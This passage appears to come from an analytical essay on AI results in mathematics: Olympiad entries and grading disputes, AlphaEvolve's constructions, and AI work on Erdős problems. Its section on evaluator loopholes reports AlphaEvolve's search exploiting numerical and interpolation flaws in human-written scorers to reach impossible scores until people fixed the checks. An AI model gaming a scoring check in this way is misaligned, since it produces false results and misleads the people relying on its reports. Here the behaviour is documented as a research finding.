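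Two of the first solutions also had human help, as the prompts suggested mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Huang and Yang regarded these as general hints that shorten the search without giving away any insight into the problem. That seems too generous for Problem 1, where the standard solution uses induction to reduce every case to the smallest one, and hardly anything difficult remains after that. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still obtained solutions "at a higher computational cost". The paper does not report how much computing the hints had saved.

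MathArena then ran Huang and Yang's code on a fairer test, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after they had released the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among the 434 students. With the scaffold it scored 94.5% and would have come third. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, since outsiders ran the test on new problems and Huang and Yang had no chance to add hints.

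Huang and Yang then put Grok-4 and GPT-5 into the same scaffold, and each solved the same five Olympiad problems without hints. The three models' baselines had ranged from 9 to 16 points. The matching results don't show that the models are equally good, because five of the six problems were of moderate difficulty and the sixth was extremely hard, so the exam could not separate models whose limits lay between those levels.

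### Whether a medal is the right comparison

In the same week as these announcements, Terence Tao described a thought experiment in which a team leader relaxes the exam conditions. The AI entries match most of the changes he described. ByteDance's model had extra days and translated questions, as AlphaProof had in 2024. Google's parallel thinking combines the results of several lines of work, much as six students might when solving a problem together. Google's general tips and Huang and Yang's original hints are forms of advice from the leader. Tao's leader also hands in only the best of several solutions. OpenAI and Google may have done this, but neither said whether it had.

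No formal rules governed AI participation, so a company could withdraw quietly, like the team leader in Tao's analogy. In a forum post, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of the contest's markers notes that students' scores are published even when they get zero on a problem. A laboratory whose model failed could make no announcement, so nobody knows how many systems attempted the 2025 problems.

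Tao concluded that comparing AI entries with one another or with the students requires a test method set by someone other than the competitors. He declined to comment on self-reported results if the methods had not been disclosed before the contest. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, called Google's solutions clear and precise and said that most were easy to follow. But he also said that the organisers could not check how much compute the companies had used, whether people had been involved or whether the results could be reproduced. Google likewise said in its announcement that the review covered only the submitted answers, not the system or process behind them.

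Some markers objected to claims that AI results had been "officially" graded. One coordinator's post describes company representatives who walked around the closing party with laptops and asked for marks on the spot. Normally, coordinators use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and discuss borderline cases to keep the marks consistent. Another grader's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" if they rested on a few individual coordinators. Neither post names a company. Dolinar's public statement about Google's 35 points is stronger support than an informal request for marks at a party, and OpenAI claimed only that its own graders had marked the work.

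Anyone could read the proofs, so this dispute matters less for their correctness than it may seem. In the replies to the coordinator's post, one reader went through both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 often went in circles. Another found the solutions they had read complete, but thought OpenAI's style was odd and so terse that it resembled private notes.

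The problems were also new. The Olympiad's selection process filters out candidates that are too similar to known problems, so a model could not just recall the solutions. One reader wondered whether Google's unusually neat approach to Problem 1 meant that the training data had included an equivalent problem, but didn't identify one. Another reader doubted that the approach was much neater than the usual one. Undisclosed prompts give slightly more reason for suspicion, because they could have contained hints. A third reader pointed out that even the number 6 in the prompt for Problem 4 would have been a large hint.

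Before the contest, Epoch AI had argued that time limits matter little compared with whether a system can solve a problem at all, since engineers can usually make it faster later. Google's progress from three days to four and a half hours fits that argument, although the faster system was of a different kind.

Tao's objection is convincing for the medals, because a gold medal is a rank among students who all work under the same conditions, and no AI entry fully shared those conditions. But by the end of July 2025, AI systems could clearly produce correct proofs of new Olympiad problems, which is a separate question from whether they merited medals.

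### Whether the five problems were already within reach

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) accepts the proofs but argues that they reveal little new ability. Its main evidence is difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. On his scale, 5 is an easy Olympiad problem and 50 is a "brutal" one.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | OpenAI and Google | ByteDance | Huang and Yang |
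|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics, geometry | 5 | Solved | Heavy setting, after the deadline | Solved, at first with a hint |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved | Geometry program, 2 seconds | Solved, at first with a hint |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved | Heavy setting | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved | Heavy setting | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved | Medium setting | Solved |
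| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

The 2025 Olympiad was one of only two since 2000 with five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems had already solved harder problems. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 from the 2024 Olympiad, rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the United States national contest. In MathArena's test, the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four answers and came fairly close on Problems 4 and 5.

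Epoch also read the solutions and found little it considered creative. Problem 3 asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition, and substituting prime numbers, the natural thing to try, gets most of the way to a solution. Both companies' models did this, as people do. Problem 6 did require creativity, and no language model found the correct answer. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model recognised that it had not solved the problem.

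Problem 1 fits the argument less well. It was the easiest for students, yet no public model solved it in MathArena's test, and ByteDance's system spent longer on it than on any other problem it solved. A person can see from a drawing that removing one line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The OpenAI and Google models proved this with paragraphs of algebra, and Epoch guesses that they needed more time to think. If that is right, more test-time compute made up for a weakness in spatial reasoning, and human difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what AI systems could already do.

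Epoch's own forecasts are another reason for caution. Shortly before the contest, it gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or produce a qualitatively creative solution. Two models solved five problems each, including Problem 3. That problem was easier than the third problem usually is, which partly explains the error. Still, the low forecast suggests that this ability was not obvious to outsiders in early July.

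Epoch does see real progress in reliability. OpenAI and Google each submitted one solution per problem, and all five were complete. This was difficult for the public models MathArena tested, which could write 32 solutions and still choose a flawed one. No checker like Lean had confirmed the prose proofs before the companies submitted them, so their systems must have reasoned better, judged their own drafts better, or both. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing how many drafts the systems wrote.

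### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, each reported that their AI systems had scored full marks, 42 points, at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 students matched that, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report. Huawei's system is called Celia, and Xiaohongshu's is dots-note-3.0. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of three models in its family. Xiaohongshu said it would release the model openly.

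The conditions addressed several complaints from 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the organisers graded the solutions. Neither news report gives the time limit, the number of attempts or the amount of computing, so it is still hard to compare the resources used to get these results. The perfect scores also don't measure a year's progress exactly, because the exam's difficulty varies so much from year to year.

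Full marks had become more common by 2026. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave that year's problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points.

*DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a post by the coding-agent company Cline, reports gold-level scores at very low cost. Cline gave every model several attempts, kept the best score on each problem and had a language model grade the answers. The reported prices cover only each model's best run, not the attempts before it.

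## AlphaEvolve's constructions and the evaluators people wrote for them

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve two months before the Olympiad. It writes computer programs rather than proofs, and these programs search for mathematical objects, such as a tightly packed arrangement of spheres or a way to multiply matrices with fewer operations. In many open problems, the goal is to find the best object of some kind. An object that beats the record is a new result, and other people can usually check it with a short program. AlphaEvolve runs such a program, called the evaluator, on every candidate during the search, and the results depend heavily on how well people have written it.

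### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user supplies. The first item is a starting program, with markers around the parts that the system may change. It can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The user also writes a prompt, which may include equations or whole papers, and the evaluator, a Python function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

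1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt with the user's instructions.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent program.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, where high scorers are more likely to become parents.

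The database also keeps some variety, so the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. In the May 2025 work, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied most of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs per problem, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions.

The system examines far more objects than those thousands. In what its users call search mode, it evolves programs that search for better objects. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One call to a language model can therefore lead to a conventional search through millions of candidates.

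### Spheres in eleven dimensions

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In eleven dimensions, mathematicians knew an arrangement of 592 spheres and had proved that no more than 868 could fit.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* how they turned this question into a score. They fixed the number of spheres and asked for that many directions. The evaluator places a sphere of radius 1 in each direction, with its centre 2 units from the centre of the middle sphere, so that the two touch. It measures the distance d between the centres of every pair of outer spheres. If d is less than 2, the spheres overlap and the evaluator adds a penalty of 2 − d. A total penalty of zero would mean the arrangement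 is valid. For 593 spheres, the evaluator checks 175,528 pairs.

Because of the penalty, the score improves with every small step toward a valid arrangement. A simpler evaluator that only accepted or rejected arrangements would give 593 spheres with one tiny overlap the same score as 593 spheres that overlap badly, so the search would have no gradual improvement in score to follow.

Computers round most numbers, so the total penalty seldom reaches exactly zero. The team accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. It produced the search methods and the coordinates, while people chose the target, defined the penalty and supplied the argument that made the result exact.

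### The results on 50 problems, and then on 67

Novikov and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on a curated set of more than 50 problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched records are probably impossible to beat, so its success rate on problems where improvement was possible is probably higher than 20%.

The improvements vary a lot in size. One of the smallest lowered an upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Another result lowered a bound for the "uncertainty inequality" in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521. However, Georgiev and colleagues list a bound of 0.3283 for the same constant from earlier work by other mathematicians, so this was an improvement only within an older formulation of the problem.

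The follow-up study by Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner covers 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. The team set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly, so readers can compare the number of successes with the number of attempts. The o3 and Olympiad announcements don't allow that comparison.

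Other people soon beat some of AlphaEvolve's records. The May 2025 work had raised a lower bound for an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns functions combined with copies of themselves, from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which calculate how to adjust a function to improve it. After seeing that result, the AlphaEvolve team ran their experiment for longer. The system also arrived at gradient methods, and some hours later it reached 0.961. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and others then raised it to 1.1731 with techniques closer to the original human constructions.

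A few experiments led to general results as well as better numbers. In one, the team expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of when an inequality about polynomials holds. Its examples suggested a slightly different answer, because the team had overlooked a consequence of one of their assumptions. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve found a general construction for sets that contain a line in every direction of a finite three-dimensional space. Deep Think proved a formula for the size of these sets, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The proofs for four and five dimensions were harder, and people checked them by hand.

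### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

The usual method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

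Saving one multiplication matters because the method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can apply it repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices this way requires five levels. Using 48 multiplications per level instead of 49 reduces the total from about 282 million to about 255 million, or about 10%.

The researchers started this search from a standard gradient method that adjusts the coefficients of a multiplication formula until the formula works. Their evaluator ran each evolved version from several random starting points on a range of matrix sizes. It gave higher scores for using fewer multiplications and for reaching that low number from a larger share of the starting points. It rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number to rule out formulas that were only approximately right. The evolved program combined 15 successive edits to the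 optimiser, the starting values and the quantity to be minimised. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. The 4-by-4 result came from a simple starting program, but for some other sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas.

Google DeepMind's announcement called the result an improvement on the best method known "in this setting". The qualification matters because, as *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out, a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman takes only 46 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. Such methods rely on ab = ba, which holds for ordinary numbers. For instance, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ equals (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂, and other entries in the answer can share the last two products. The trick fails when the entries are themselves matrices, which generally don't satisfy ab = ba. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods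 in a footnote. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had earlier found a repeatable method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Mathematicians soon improved on the new method, which used the square root of −1 even when the matrices contained only real numbers. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic) gave a version with only rational coefficients. Dumas (2026) later gave a variant with smaller rounding errors. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI lists 48 as the fewest multiplications known for a method that can be applied recursively over the complex or rational numbers, and considers it unlikely to be the minimum.

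A construction such as the 48-multiplication method gives only an upper limit on the number of operations needed to multiply very large n-by-n matrices, in this case about n^2.79. A theorem can also rule out faster methods. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released such a proof in November 2026, showing that about n^2.25 operations are enough and that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

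### Loopholes in the evaluators

An evaluator can score an object but cannot show that no better one exists. AlphaEvolve could therefore raise the lower bound for the kissing number to 593 but could not lower the upper bound of 868. Counterexamples to a conjecture by Erdős and András Gyárfás had no obvious score, so the team had to invent one that penalised every cycle in a graph whose length was a power of two. The search covered graphs with up to 40 vertices and found no counterexample.

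The search keeps whatever scores highest, so it tends to exploit any mistake in the evaluator that raises the score, even when the score itself is sensible. On the first problem the team tried, they let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated an integral from it numerically. The search always ended with extremely irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the numerical method failed on them. The team later concluded that they should have allowed only functions made of flat steps of fixed width.

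Their experiment on triangles in graphs shows in more detail how a loophole works. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large graph can have, given its share of all possible edges. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could recover it. They asked it for 100 lists of numbers without saying what the lists were for. The evaluator turned each list into a graph and plotted its share of triangles against its share of edges. It then joined the 100 points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize.

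AlphaEvolve soon got an area smaller than the proven minimum. The true boundary is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc runs below it, through combinations of edge and triangle density that no graph can have. For example, a graph with half of all possible edges may have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of the edges must have at least 22.2% of the triangles. Halfway between them, at 58.3% of the edges, the straight line gives 11.1% of the triangles, but the true minimum is 11.9%. The search had come to place its points where the lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible.

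The team fixed this by replacing the straight lines with provable bounds. Removing edges never creates triangles, so a graph's share of triangles is an upper bound on the minimum at every smaller share of edges. Adding edges raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of edges. With these rules, the two graphs in the example show only that the minimum share of triangles is no more than 22.2% when the share of edges is 58.3%. To lower that figure, AlphaEvolve had to find actual graphs with shares of edges between those of the two graphs, and it then converged on the correct curve.

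Other repairs were simpler. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the search could have exploited rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator required the contacts to lie inside a cube of side length 100. For the uncertainty inequality, the team wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For some polynomials, they checked values at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards.

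Impossible scores are easy to notice when the right answer is known, as it was for triangles. On an open problem, a small false improvement would look just like a discovery. A separate, stricter check of the final construction can catch the error, so loopholes in the evaluator need not lead to false theorems, but people have to design that check too.

### What hints in the prompt changed

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that good advice in the prompt almost always led to a significantly better result. They give several comparisons:

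- **Difference bases.** The task was to find a set of whole numbers whose differences cover every number up to some limit, using as few numbers as possible. Without advice, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better). After the team showed it code for a known type of set, it reached 2.6390.
- **Erdős discrepancy problem.** The task was to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums never go beyond 2 in either direction. Progress slowed at a length of 200. When the prompt suggested sequences with a multiplicative pattern, the system reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.
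- **Nikodym sets.** These are sets in a finite plane of q² points, and smaller ones are better. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that were smaller than the whole plane by about q log q points. The team then told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how. It immediately found much smaller sets, and eventually it achieved the full saving.

The Nikodym hint was only that a better answer existed, with no method for finding it. Nobody can honestly give that hint on an open problem. If the prompt mentions the known answer, tests on solved problems may therefore overstate how well the system would do on open ones.

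### Compute, model strength and failures

The team studied computing costs on another autocorrelation problem, which they chose because its evaluator is fast. They varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20 and averaged over 10 to 100 experiments per setting. Runs with more threads beat the old record sooner but used more model calls in total, so a user willing to wait would pay less.

They also compared a strong language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much overall. It beat the old record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the strong model sometimes did worse than mixed runs, perhaps because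 the weaker model added variety. The best choice of model therefore depends on the problem, and the cost of solving an easy one is a poor guide to the cost of the kissing-number result.

AlphaEvolve sometimes failed to find constructions that people already knew. On one problem about sums and differences, it reached about 1.21 in a few hours without hints, while a known construction gives 1.2715. Its record-setting packing of hexagons was slightly asymmetric, and a person later refined it. It found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but those conjectures may well be true.

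Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that are already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. Their examples support this, although they used models that are now well out of date.

### Simpler methods with the same evaluators

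In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used nine of the May 2025 problems to test how much the evolutionary loop itself contributed. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same kind, with two much simpler methods. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, a prompt with very little mathematical advice, and models from the Gemini 2.5 family.

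The first simple method was random sampling, which is best-of-n with the evaluator as the grader. The second generated programs in rounds of 20, and the prompt for each new round also included three programs chosen at random from those that had run successfully in the previous round. Neither method used the central idea of evolution, which is to favour high-scoring programs as parents.

| Problem | Better | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sampling in rounds |
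|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
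| Distance ratio for 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sampling in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and random sampling did so on four. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and another run might have gone better or worse. Their tuning slightly favoured ShinkaEvolve, but it still showed no clear advantage.

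The AlphaEvolve column is not a controlled comparison. Gideoni and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's budget as unknown but probably much higher, and think it had more expert advice, but it used older models. For $20, sampling in rounds matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, the same four where sampling beat the earlier record in the table. On the kissing number, the best-known of the headline results, sampling reached 438 spheres, far short of the record of 592.

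How people set up the problem mattered more. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that the programs could search a wider class of functions with fewer numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement was about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's under the old setup, but mathematicians had reached a better result, 0.3283, by other means.

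ShinkaEvolve's prompt for packing circles includes the best known value and advice such as putting larger circles near the centre. With that prompt, the system reached its best result in all three runs, compared with one in three when Gideoni and colleagues removed the advice. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, probably because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes.

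Other open systems have also come close to AlphaEvolve's results. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a better packing of 26 circles, from a run that Gideoni and colleagues put at 150 rounds and about $12. The gain over AlphaEvolve was only about 0.0001. Georgiev and colleagues passed the newer records in a brief run, and note that more computing keeps improving this packing in the later decimal places. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beating ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine under equal budgets. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, OpenEvolve failed to complete three of the nine problems and found only 348 spheres for the kissing number. They had to run it with different models, so those scores are not directly comparable with the rest.

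These experiments suggest that success on such problems depends mostly on a capable model and a good evaluator, and less on the details of the evolutionary loop. People supplied the evaluator, the class of objects to search and the advice in the prompt.

### Hours or months of preparation

Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, and they expect a traditional numerical approach would typically take significantly longer. At three hours each, preparing 67 problems would take one person about five working weeks, which is very little time for work across so many areas of mathematics.

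Other expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system. The two accounts probably describe different work. Most of the 67 problems already had a precise statement and a known record in the literature, and the team could reuse search mode from one problem to the next. The experts in the other study had to work out what to ask for as they went. Georgiev and colleagues also say that they got better at prompting with practice, and the average of a few hours doesn't include that learning time.

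## Erdős problems: the attempts and checking behind the solved ones

AlphaEvolve's users started from a known record and a program that could score every attempt to beat it. Most of Paul Erdős's problems ask for a proof, so nobody can write such a program. People also haven't always known which of the problems were still unsolved. Erdős, who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems. He often offered cash prizes, ranging from $10 to thousands of dollars for the problems he thought hardest or most important.

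In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these problems on a website. He built it for his own use and half expected nobody else to visit, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them open, and AI companies and hobbyists were using it as an informal benchmark.

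### What "open" means

Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar working definition, under which a problem is open if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A problem can meet either definition even if nobody has tried to solve it.

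Such searches often fail because Erdős scattered his questions over so many papers that later authors could answer one without knowing he had asked it. A 1981 paper settles Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing that it did. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team.

The problems also vary greatly in difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom writes that many of those solved by AI were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website listed them, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Other Erdős problems have occupied specialists for decades. Problem 1, for example, dates from 1931. The number of solved problems therefore means little unless one knows which problems they were.

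### The October 2025 announcement

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to search the literature when it pointed him to a published solution of a problem on Bloom's list. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more. In October 2025 Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, turned this into a much larger claim. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

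The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found papers he did not know about, and called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (also quoted in Smithsonian magazine). Weil deleted the post.

Weil's claim lacked a check on who had found the proofs first. A proof checker would not have prevented this mistake, because the proofs were presumably correct. The choice of problems also made the mistake more likely. A list of problems marked as open contains very hard ones, neglected easy ones, and some that people solved long ago in papers nobody had linked to Erdős's questions. A model will do best on the last two groups.

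The search was still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list the ten solved problems and ten others on which the model found notable partial progress in published work. They point out that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. Over the following months, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through similar literature searches.

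Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 without human help. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

### Aletheia and 700 open problems

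Google DeepMind had already run a much larger search that month. Between 2 and 9 December, Feng and colleagues ran its agent Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia writes, checks and revises solutions in a loop much like Huang and Yang's (Google DeepMind, 2026). A verifier checks each solution in ordinary language, and if it finds a critical flaw, the agent starts again.

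The verifier passed 212 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates, and the team accepted that some of their judgments would be rough. A smaller group of specialists then reviewed the 27, consulting outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The final grades were as follows.

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all 700 |
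|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 | | 100% |
| Responses passed by the AI verifier | 212 | 30% | 30% |
| Responses that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 94% | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 21% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 | 31% | 0.6% |

The team could not give a clear mark to 12 responses, for example because the question was open-ended. Another 137 contained fundamental errors, so more than two-thirds of the graded proofs that passed Aletheia's own check were wrong. This would be expected from an imperfect checker when few attempts are correct. The team did not grade the 488 responses that the verifier held back, so nobody knows how many of them were correct proofs.

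### Correct proofs of the wrong question

Of the 63 technically correct responses, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Many of the questions became trivial as Aletheia read them. The misreading often came from an ambiguous technical term, such as "convolution", which can mean two different ways of combining sequences. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations.

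In other cases the problem statement was faulty. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia produced a correct, non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then told the team that his wording was flawed.

Formal proofs would have helped with only part of this work. In a Lean community (2026) discussion, Joseph Myers observed that if AI systems formalised their own proofs, Lean could separate the 137 flawed ones from the 63 correct ones. It could not identify the 13 that answered the intended question. Another reason Feng and colleagues used ordinary language is that Lean contains only a tiny part of the research literature, so a model working in it has fewer known theorems to build on.

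### How nine new solutions became four

In five of the 13 responses that answered the right question, Aletheia had found a published solution. In four more it produced its own proof, and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the earlier proofs, but it could still have learned the ideas in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

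That left four apparently new results, down from a peak of nine. The count fell as the team searched further, showed the solutions to outside experts and published them. Each time, the reason was that someone had found earlier work, not an error in a proof. Jiang and colleagues still report five new results and eight already in the literature, but Feng and colleagues had changed those counts to four and nine by 5 February 2026.

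They do not think any of the four would make a research paper on its own. The answer to Problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem, and the results on Problems 654 and 1040 are partial. Problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, is the most interesting. People working with Aletheia and Deep Think later generalised its solution in a separate paper.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof and disagreed about whether it was correct. The proof justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this as common knowledge, but the fifth found it too loose and marked the proof wrong. They never agreed, so the paper prints a proof from a later run, made for another experiment on problems the team already knew Aletheia could solve. People also rewrote all the published solutions and corrected small errors, such as wrong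 exponents in a theorem cited for Problem 652, without changing the main arguments.

The account of the grading names 18 people who contributed mathematics but does not give their hours. According to the account, the longest step was establishing what Erdős had meant and whether somebody had already answered his question. If the first reading took one hour for each of the 212 responses, and the specialists spent ten hours on each of the 27 finalists, the total would be about 480 hours, or 120 for each new result. These times are guesses, but they show how human checking could easily become the main cost of such a project.

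### Tao on the missing failures

On 17 January 2026 Tao (2026) warned that the public evidence on AI tools and open problems is highly skewed, because people have little reason to report failed attempts, while they do report successes, which also spread further on social media. He put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that still meant roughly six to a dozen solved, overwhelmingly among the easiest.

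Tao based this estimate on a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded both failed and successful attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* covers the estimate alongside a solution to Problem 281 that Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. An older solution to Problem 281 later turned up too, though the model's proof was different.

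In August, Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that announcements frequently leave out the number of attempts, the computing, the human scaffolding, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He also described a growing backlog on Bloom's site, where no expert had volunteered to check many of the dozens of AI-generated proofs. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves.

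### How the public record treats human help

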